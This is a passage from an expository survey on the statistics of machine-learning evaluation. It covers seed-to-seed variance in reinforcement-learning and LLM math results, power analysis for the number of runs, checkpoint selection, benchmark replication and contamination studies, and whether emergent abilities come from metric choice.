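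Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, ten times on AIME'24, a math contest with 30 questions. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between evaluations. Averaging ten evaluations reduces that noise to 1.5 points. A single evaluation at 28.7% on 30 questions has a total standard error of 8.3 points, and removing the variation between evaluations leaves √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points, from the choice of questions. More evaluations don't reduce that part, although some of it cancels when two models take the same test.

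### Simulated robots and Atari games

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, ran into this problem years before language model researchers did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, a standard test found a highly significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). This shows that five runs can mislead, but it doesn't show how often, because HalfCheetah was a particularly bad case.

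Picking the best runs made this worse. Henderson and colleagues point out that some papers had reported only their best few runs, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several codebases included a search for the best seed.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how reliable results from only a few runs are. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical paper would have found. Most earlier results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. The usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. One algorithm appeared better than another that had beaten it in the published scores.

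They recommend the *interquartile mean* instead. It pools the scores from every game and run, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A single extreme run therefore has little influence, and the result is much less noisy than the median. But the interquartile mean doesn't correct for selection, and it can miss real changes on games where an algorithm always does very badly or very well, because those scores are discarded.

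### The Sober Look re-evaluation

By 2025, many papers had reported that reinforcement learning improved small language models at math, often based on contests with 30 or 40 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran nine such models with 20 evaluation seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure is probably a gap between high and low runs, since independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. One extra correct answer on AIME'24 adds 3.3 points, and the best of ten evaluations of the R1-Distill model, with no further training, would still beat its average by about 7.4 points.

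The same model's AIME'24 score, averaged over ten seeds, also varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 4 points among five such averages, so hardware probably accounts for some of the difference.

The researchers then retested 23 trained models under one standard setup, with ten seeds on the three small contests and three seeds on three larger benchmarks. The table gives some of the results as average accuracy before and after that training. *Supervised fine-tuning* means training a model to imitate worked solutions, here mostly from stronger models.

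| Model | Training | AIME'24 (%) | MATH500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 28.9 | 84.9 → 85.1 | 52.4 → 53.2 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 34.7 | 84.9 → 86.6 | 52.4 → 53.9 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 36.3 | 84.9 → 87.9 | 52.4 → 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 84.9 → 87.8 | 52.4 → 55.5 |
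| Light-R1 | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-7B | 52.3 → 53.0 | 94.1 → 93.5 | 67.3 → 68.0 |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 64.3 → 79.4 | 29.0 → 43.8 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 | 30.1 → 47.6 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 → 30.5 | 77.1 → 88.3 | 38.7 → 55.6 |

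The gains that shrank or disappeared were mostly from reinforcement learning on the R1-Distill models, which could already reason well. Open-RS, for example, had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the retest found no significant improvement. Gains clearly held for reinforcement learning on Qwen base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and for supervised fine-tuning.

Among the models built on R1-Distill, Hochlehnert and colleagues accept only DeepScaleR as a robust improvement. That judgment is a little too harsh on FastCuRL. One of their charts compares each model's average with the full spread of the baseline's individual runs, but an average of ten runs is much less noisy than a single run. On AIME'24, FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points is 3.7 standard errors, and DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is 3.2. Both gains remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the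 nine methods tested on the 1.5B model, though DeepScaleR's only narrowly. STILL-3's gain, at 2.6 standard errors, does not. The stronger argument for DeepScaleR is that its gain carried over more fully to AIME'25.

Luck in sampled answers doesn't explain all of the shrinkage in reported gains. The Open-RS developers averaged 32 answers per question, which would leave a standard error of only about one point. Different test settings, a badly measured baseline or the choice of checkpoint could also have contributed. The retest used the models that developers had released rather than repeating the training. It shows that OpenThinker is better than the model it started from, but not how much that model would improve if it were trained again with the same recipe.

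### A ranking that held up

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TGRL* that repeated evaluation confirmed the original ranking. Their method mixes cautious and more random attempts at each training problem. They compared it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, then repeated the evaluation with five seeds on the three small contests. The table shows TGRL's lead in percentage points.

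| Model size and contest | Original lead | Average lead over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, AIME'24 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 14B, AIME'25 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 14B, AMC'23 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 32B, AIME'24 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 32B, AIME'25 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 32B, AMC'23 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

The same method led in all six comparisons, and its average lead rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4.1 points. The largest original lead shrank by more than half, to 3.0 points, as expected from regression to the mean. Lin and colleagues write that the AIME gaps consistently exceed the individual standard deviations, but this 3.0-point gap is smaller than TGRL's standard deviation of 3.3. It is about 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant on its own.

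The appendix describes repeating the evaluation but not the training. Some of the standard deviations, up to 4.1 points, are surprisingly large for evaluations that average 16 answers per question. Sampling alone should give at most 2.3 points on 30 questions, so something else may have varied. The repeat also included only one competitor, GRPO. DAPO, a stronger competitor, was 0.4 points behind TGRL on AIME'25 at the larger size, and that comparison was not repeated.

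### Training again

Repeating the training can reverse a conclusion that looks reliable within each run. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using a measure called the dependence gap. Three training seeds gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 under the accuracy reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 under the faithfulness reward. The second seed alone would have shown a large advantage for the faithfulness reward, while the third would have favored the accuracy reward. Every run's result was statistically significant by its own internal test because that test couldn't account for variation between training runs.

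Other gains are large enough to survive more runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained AI agents for machine-learning work with three seeds per method, and every run of its new method beat every run of the standard one. If the methods were equally good, that would still happen by chance one time in 20. The size of the gap is stronger evidence, because the standard method's three runs scored between 46.8% and 48.8% on familiar kinds of tasks, while the new method averaged 20.8 points more. All the runs started from the same partly trained model, so the spread between seeds reflects only chance variation in the reinforcement-learning stage.

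Three runs can also give similar scores by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, this made the confidence intervals on two tasks narrower with three seeds than with 20. On most tasks, though, going beyond five seeds added little precision.

### How many runs does a gain need?

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applies power analysis to this question for simulated robots. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) does the same for language models, using a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs.

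Suppose we train n models with each method. Each average has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation between runs, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) for n gives:

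n = 2.80² × 2σ² / Δ²

With σ = 5 points, the numerator is about 392, so detecting a true gain of 5 points takes 392/25, or about 16, runs per method. A 3-point gain takes 44 runs per method, and a 2-point gain takes 99, or 198 training runs across both methods.

Detecting a gain half as large equally well takes four times as many runs, because the standard error must also be halved and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

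With one run per method, a true 5-point gain would be significant only 11% of the time, and only if the measured gain was at least 13.9 points. If a researcher trains five models with a new method that is no better than the baseline and compares the best one with a single baseline run, the new method will appear 5.8 points better on average.

The required number of runs depends heavily on σ. The standard method in *MLToolBench* has a one-point spread, so the formula gives about four runs per method for a 2-point gain, though slightly more would be needed in practice because σ has to be estimated. Sampling more answers per question reduces σ when some of it comes from noise in the sampled answers. Suppose the 5-point σ combines 3 points from training and 4 from sampled answers (3² + 4² = 5²). More answers can then lower σ to nearly 3, but no further, so a 2-point gain would still need about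 36 runs per method, down from 99.

Verma applied this standard to earlier claims in the same project, with mixed results. A claim that storing a model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format caused no loss of quality had rested on one seed, and Verma retracted it. A large early plateau in a math experiment held up, and the evidence that one kind of training harmed the model's step-by-step reasoning was stronger than first reported.

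### Choosing a checkpoint

Even a single training run offers many chances to select a lucky result, because developers can test every checkpoint and report the best. Verma describes a search agent that scored 66.7% on one set of about 36 trivia questions and 41.7% on another. On 500 questions from each source, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%. With 36 questions, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the ranking of checkpoints depends largely on chance. Results from a later 500-question evaluation differed from the first by more than luck in the questions would explain. The best version of the agent averaged 30.8% in one and about 23.1% in the other, and Verma hasn't found the reason.

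In the Atari study, Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers had reported the highest score reached during training, while others reported the score at the end. An algorithm called CURL had seemed better than an older one, DER, partly because of this difference. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, by its highest score during training, DER did far better than CURL's published result.

Selection can also inflate the baseline. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined two checkpoints from one run into a new model. It scored 54.2% on AIME'24, compared with 50.8% for the best of the run's 19 tested checkpoints. If those 19 were equally good, picking the best would inflate the baseline by about six points, biasing the comparison against the new model. But the new model also benefited from selection, because the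 researchers chose the rule for combining checkpoints after their initial math experiments, and the rule's setting scored highest of the nine they tried. The 3.3-point lead is four more correct answers out of 120, or about 0.7 standard errors.

They fixed the rule before using it on a coding model, which makes that test more informative. The combined model scored 83.7%, compared with 82.8% for the best original checkpoint. The settings on either side of the chosen one scored 81.1% and 83.2%, so the 0.9-point lead could still be luck.

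## Do benchmark results hold on fresh questions?

Researchers have compared thousands of models on the same few public test sets, often for years. When a researcher keeps a change because it raised the test score, the gain reflects some luck as well as any real improvement. After a decade of this, a field's methods could in principle suit those test questions but do no better than older methods on new ones.

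Test scores can be inflated more when researchers use earlier test results to build new models than when they pick the best of a fixed group. Suppose 1,000 programs answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random. The best program will score about 51.6%. If a researcher reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and then takes the majority vote of all 1,000 on each question, the result will score about 60% on this test but still only 50% on new questions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) puts the possible bias from such strategies at around √(k/n) for k models and n questions, compared with only around √(log(k)/n) for models fixed in advance.

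To find out whether this has happened, researchers can collect new questions in the same way as the old ones, run existing models on them, and compare both the scores and the order of the models with the original results. *EvalBuilder* (2026) points out that a new test can keep the models in the same order while shifting or compressing all their scores. The order is enough for choosing between two models, but deciding whether a model is good enough for a job requires knowing how high it scores.

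### New photos for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks. In ImageNet, a model must choose the right label for a photo out of 1,000, while CIFAR-10 uses tiny images and ten labels. The researchers collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original image sources, following the original labeling instructions.

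Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Accuracy may drop like this because researchers fitted their models to the old images, because the new images are harder, or because the new sample is unlucky. With 10,000 images, bad luck accounts for about one point at most.

Separating the other two explanations requires comparing the scores of many models. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones on the new images. If overfitting were the cause, they should have lost more, because they had more opportunity to benefit from tuning on the old images. Each additional point on the old test went with about 1.1 additional points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models also barely changed. The original ImageNet leader came third on the new images, the new leader had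 been fourth, and the early model AlexNet was 64th both times.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. They acknowledged that their test would miss overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same number of points.

They also showed how easily the level can move. Online workers had looked at each candidate photo and decided whether it showed the named object. The share who said yes is the photo's *selection frequency*. The researchers made three test sets from the same pool of photos, all with correct labels:

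| Rule for choosing the new photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original photos | 73% | −11.8 |
| Take photos with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| Take the photos with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 |

The main results come from the first set, now known as ImageNet-v2. Judged by selection frequency, its photos were slightly easier than the originals, which averaged 71%, yet accuracy on them was nearly 12 points lower.

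### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests offer a cleaner test, because the site usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see only their public scores until the contest ends, when the private scores determine the winner. With a random split, neither part is systematically harder, so a consistent drop from public to private scores suggests overfitting.

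In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In 29 of these, the average public score was within about two points of the average private score, and was lower about as often as it was higher. The other five had larger gaps but also obvious problems. One did not split its data randomly, another took all of its roughly 4,000 test cases from seven people, and three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 cases.

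An average over all submissions can hide a winner's curse at the top, so the researchers also looked at the best 10% by public score. In the four contests with the most submissions, the gap between public and private scores in this group was at most about one point, and in one contest the private scores were higher. There were still signs of mild overfitting, since gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts.

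The Kaggle contests had very large test sets. The most popular had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test cases. Even if all the submissions had been equally good and their errors independent, chance would have raised the top score by only about 0.4 points. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and a year's AIME contest has 30, so the Kaggle results are weak evidence that scores on those benchmarks are free of overfitting.

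### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and colleagues offer one reason why years of reuse did so little damage to ImageNet as a benchmark. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Models this similar share much of their luck on a test set, and shared luck doesn't help one model outrank another.

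The effect is useful but modest. That level of agreement implies a correlation of about 0.6 between models' errors, which reduces the inflation of the top score by a little over a third under the √(1−ρ) rule. Mania and colleagues calculate that similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models and still have a 95% probability that every score is within one point of its true value. But most of the protection comes from the size of the test. ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to give the same guarantee for about 257,000 models without taking similarity into account, provided nobody designs the models in response to test results.

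Recht and colleagues mention another possible safeguard for models that people design in response to test results, based on work by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt. Researchers mostly ignore scores that don't beat the previous record, so little information about the test set reaches later models. The voting trick with random programs works only because the researcher uses every score.

### Regression to the mean inside ImageNet-v2

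*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the nearly 12-point drop to selection on noisy ratings, which made the new photos harder than their ratings suggested.

They explain the mistake with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and the coins in pile B are fair. To find coins in pile B that match those in pile A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass. The chosen coins' recorded flips are identical to those of pile A, but in ten more flips they will average five heads. Rechecking the original flips can't reveal the problem, because the coins were chosen for those results.

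Matching the photos introduced the same kind of error. Only about ten workers rated each photo, so its measured selection frequency was partly luck. ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the confusing photos from their collection, while the new candidates from Flickr included many more of them. Suppose a photo from each group has a measured selection frequency of 75%. The Flickr photo is more likely to be a confusing one with lucky ratings, and the ImageNet photo is more likely to be a clear one with unlucky ratings. If new workers rated them, each photo's selection frequency would tend to move towards its own group's average. Matching photos on their first ratings therefore tends to pair a harder Flickr photo with an easier ImageNet photo.

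Using more workers per photo reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a simplified model with n workers per photo, a share n/(n + c) of the matched set has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest resembles the unfiltered Flickr pool. The value of c is larger when the photos' true frequencies are more alike. If c is 4, ten workers leave 29% of the set effectively unfiltered, and 40 workers leave 9%.

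Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers rate each photo. The original photos averaged 85.2% and the ImageNet-v2 photos 80.7%, so the new set, which had appeared to be two points ahead, was 4.5 points behind. Both averages were higher than in 2019, probably because the new study screened its workers, but the workers didn't know which set each photo came from.

The bias also appeared in the 2019 ratings. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five ratings per photo instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14. When they matched photos on five ratings and compared those ratings with the remaining ones, the ratings used for matching were 2 to 3 points too high.

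To correct the drop, they asked how accurate the models would be if the new photos had the same true selection frequencies as the originals. They estimated this in three ways:

- **Reweighting the new photos by the 40 new ratings** reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty ratings are still noisy, so some of the bias remained.
- **The jackknife** leaves out one rating at a time to see how the estimate depends on the number of ratings, then extrapolates to an unlimited number. This reduced the drop to 4.6 points.
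- **A statistical model of the noise** estimates the distribution of true frequencies and how accuracy changes with them. This gave a drop of 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5.

By the last estimate, about 8 of the original 11.7 points came from how the researchers matched the photos. The remaining 3.6 points could reflect some overfitting, but also other differences between the two sets of photos. For example, the original photos satisfied both ImageNet's first raters and the new ones, while the ImageNet-v2 photos satisfied only recent raters.

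The correction also weakened one of the arguments that the models hadn't overfit. Each additional point on the original test now corresponded to 1.01 additional points on the new one instead of 1.13, with a margin of error of 0.09. It is therefore now unclear whether later models lose less than earlier ones or more. Even at the low end of that margin, 92% of each improvement would still carry over.

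### Language models on new problems

A language model's score can also drop on new questions because of contamination. The first large replication used GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new grade school math problems modeled on GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write the problems without AI help for their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

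The new problems were written to match the difficulty of those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models that predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models still lost up to 8 points on the new problems, and most versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them. For a model with a true score of 80%, chance would typically make the two scores differ by about 1.6 points, so chance alone can't explain a drop of 8. The largest drop among many models is itself an extreme result, though, so it is probably a little exaggerated. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests memorization.

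The leading models of the time lost little or no accuracy on the new problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that strong models can solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, since the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting. Even the models that lost accuracy had learned some math. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

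Math contests provide fresh questions every year. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on them within hours or days of the event. To check for contamination, they compared scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on AIME 2024 than expected from the human results, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40 points better. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest.

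The general AIME gap is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. Each contest has only 30 questions and every model answers the same ones, so a set that happens to suit language models better than people would raise all their scores together. Such a set can't easily explain why one model gained so much more than the rest. The order of the models was fairly stable, with rank correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and a third contest, CMIMC. New contests can also contain problems that aren't entirely new. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems online, though most were easy and didn't affect the overall results.

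The largest drop is in programming. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,319 recent software issues, collected automatically. With the same settings, a coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of the new tasks. The paper suggests possible overfitting to the older benchmark, partly because the agent solved 23.0% of the new tasks from repositories in the original SWE-bench and 18.9% of those from other repositories. That difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. It is also much smaller than the overall drop, since even on new tasks from the original repositories the agent scored 20 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified.

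Much of the gap may come from how people chose the old tasks. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) explains that professional developers vetted SWE-bench Verified because the original benchmark contained unsolvable tasks. The new benchmark had only automatic checks. The older issues in the new benchmark are more likely to be in a model's training data, but the agent didn't clearly do better on them.

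*BenchChecker* (2026) instead removed leaked questions from two existing coding benchmarks and rescored the ten best entries on each. Scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more programming languages. On SWE-bench Verified, scores for entries that used the same family of models fell by similar amounts (8 to 11%), so these entries would mostly have kept their order. But removing questions can also change a test's difficulty, so the falls don't measure contamination alone.

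Rewording questions gives a similar result. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that model rankings largely held on paraphrased questions, but accuracy fell.

The overall ranking of a wide range of models can be stable even if the order of models with similar scores is unreliable. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, so many pairs with similar scores could switch places by chance without changing the overall ranking much.

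### Tests made of questions that models failed

Some benchmark makers select questions because existing models get them wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions in dozens of subjects, is a prominent example. Its makers offered $500,000 in prizes, according to Balunovic and colleagues, and screened proposed questions by trying them on leading models.

Building a benchmark from questions that a model failed makes that model look worse than it is. Suppose a model has no chance of answering 500 candidate questions and a 20% chance of answering each of another 500. On one attempt, it will fail all of the first group and about 400 of the second. The model's starting score on a benchmark made of these 900 failures is 0%. If it takes the test again, it will get about 80 questions right and score 8.9%, without having improved. Keeping only questions that the model failed on all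 five of five attempts would reduce the retest score to 4.9%.

Developers who compare a new model with an old one should therefore use the old model's retest score. But a retest corrects only for luck, and the test may also have selected for the old model's real weaknesses. Suppose models A and B can each reliably answer half of all candidate questions, and which questions A can answer is unrelated to which ones B can. On a test made of A's failures, A will score 0% every time and B will score about 50%, though they are equally good overall.

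### Which questions change between versions?

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much a model's results on individual questions change when its developer updates it. It compared two pairs of small models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model. Overall accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

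These small gains were the net result of larger changes in both directions. By Cacioli's criterion, the newer Qwen model did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. It did worse in law and better in economics, physics and psychology. For the Llama pair, the paper gives inconsistent totals of 426 and 591 changed questions, so the Qwen figures are safer to use.

The criterion for a reliable change is too loose for some questions. It uses one average standard error for all questions, and in practice it counts any change of two or more correct answers out of ten. If both versions had exactly a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores would differ by at least two about half the time. Cacioli also compared the counts of changes with those obtained by randomly swapping the version labels. For Qwen, the resulting threshold is what we'd expect if the swaps kept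 the total number of changes fixed. If they did, the comparison shows only whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the changes exceed noise.

Most of the Qwen changes are too large to be due to chance. Among the questions counted as changed, the median shift was nine answers out of ten. For the Llama pair, the median shift was five out of ten and the answers varied more between attempts, so chance probably explains more of those changes.

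Changes also depended heavily on how often the older Qwen model had answered a question correctly. Excluding questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, the older model answered 273 questions correctly at most 20% of the time. The newer model did reliably better on 226 of these and reliably worse on none. Among questions the older model had nearly always answered correctly, most changes were for the worse.

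The pattern that Cacioli describes as regression toward the middle can arise in two ways. One is chance. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and will then average one correct answer in the next ten. The other is a *floor effect*. The score on a question the model never answered correctly can't fall, so any change must be an improvement. Perfect scores have a matching *ceiling effect*, because they can't rise. Running the older model ten more times would show how much of the pattern is due to chance, because only that part would appear without an update. For Qwen that part is probably small, since the model gave very consistent answers.

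A benchmark made only of those 273 difficult questions would have shown 226 improvements and no losses, even though the update raised overall accuracy by only 2.8 points. Retesting the older model would hardly change that result. To show any losses, the benchmark would also need to include questions that the older model could answer.

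## Do emergent abilities come from the choice of tasks, metrics and runs?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against model size, performance stays close to guessing and then rises well above it. GPT-3, for example, got almost nothing right on an arithmetic test until it had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller versions. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, tests of small models give no warning of what larger ones will do. (Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, is a different phenomenon with a similar name.)

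A graph like this depends on which tasks researchers show, which metric they use and how many training runs they plot. The most sudden curves attract the most attention. The metric usually gives each answer full credit or none. Because training is expensive, researchers usually plot only one run for each model size.

### The most sudden curves

Wei and colleagues illustrate emergence with eight graphs, four of them from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Wei later compiled a longer list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, but we can't work out how common sudden jumps are from lists of striking cases.

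Selection can make an ability seem to emerge even when a model is only guessing. Suppose a model guesses on 200 tasks with 100 yes-or-no questions each. Its best score will average about 64%, and if smaller models stayed near 50% on that task, the larger model will seem to have gained an ability. But this can't explain the largest published jumps. On MMLU's 14,042 four-option questions, a guessing model's score typically differs from 25% by only about 0.4 points, and the largest models in the 2022 paper beat guessing by far more than that.

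Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) warn in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that BIG-Bench offers a huge number of curves to search. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and estimate a total of around a million combinations, although these numbers multiply to 88,000.

To search that many curves, researchers use an *emergence score*, which divides the total rise by the typical change in score between neighboring model sizes (the square root of the median squared change). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5, below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used. The emergence score can also be misleadingly high. Model scores of 25.0%, 25.1%, 25.0% and 27.0% give an emergence score of 20, because the first three models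 happened to score almost the same. A search for high emergence scores therefore partly selects curves whose small models scored alike by chance.

### Ten correct tokens in a row

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the choice of metric creates many of the jumps. A language model writes one *token* (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long and the model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

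They assume that loss per token, −ln p, falls smoothly as models grow. In the table below, the loss starts at 0.8 and halves with each step up in size.

| Model | Each token correct | Average wrong tokens out of ten | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 3 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 4 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 6 (largest) | 98% | 0.2 | 78% |

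The number of wrong tokens falls steadily across the models, yet the share of fully correct answers rises from 2% to 61% between the second model and the fifth.

Short tests and missing model sizes make the jump look sharper. The smallest model gets about one question in 3,000 right, so on a 100-question test it will nearly always score zero, and the second model will score zero about one time in six. If a developer trained only models 1, 2 and 5, the graph would show two failures and then a success. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had a similar gap, between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

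"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric could explain sudden jumps in ability on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When GPT-3 models' answers were given partial credit by counting wrong tokens, the same answers showed smooth improvement as the models grew. Under the strict metric, which required the whole answer to be correct, using many more questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. The paper also deliberately produced a jump with small image-recognition networks. As they grew, these networks got steadily better at reading single handwritten digits, but they seemed to gain the ability suddenly when a point required reading up to ten digits without a mistake.

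Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving at model sizes where scores were still flat. They considered the metric an incomplete explanation, though, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long run of correct tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a cutoff. A model that raises its probability for the correct option from 10% to 30% gets no credit if it gives another option 35%. When they rescored the LaMDA model family with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared on the tasks they examined. But a cutoff on each question makes the average score jump only if many questions cross it at about the same model size. If they crossed it at different sizes, the average would rise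 smoothly.

They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei identified on BIG-Bench appeared under two pass-or-fail metrics. This would be stronger evidence if we knew how often BIG-Bench uses those metrics. If 92% of all the curves were scored with those two metrics, jumps would be no more common under them than under the others.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, then improved. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt changes in several continuous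 measures at the same point in training.

Some tasks are also impossible for small models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever the metric. So not every threshold is an artifact, but this result doesn't show how many of the published jumps have such a cause.

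Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported cases of emergence seem to come from the analysis, but they don't claim that emergence is impossible. They also concede that the best metric depends on what people want. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one with a single wrong digit, so the strict metric can be the right measure of usefulness even if it is a poor guide to how the model is changing.

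### Two hundred models that learned to add

A graph with one run per size can't show whether another run would have jumped at the same size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers and 250 to count from one number to another, changing only the seed. They then tested the models on longer problems than any in training, such as 40-digit sums after training on at most 35 digits.

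At many model sizes, some runs succeeded on the longer problems, others almost completely failed, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

To see how this can produce sudden curves, suppose that each run either succeeds or fails, and that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five increasing model sizes. The average success rate rises in a straight line. But if we train one model at each size, there is a 57% chance that the graph will show failures up to some size and successes at every larger size. The jump could come between any two neighboring sizes. Most of the other graphs would go up and down.

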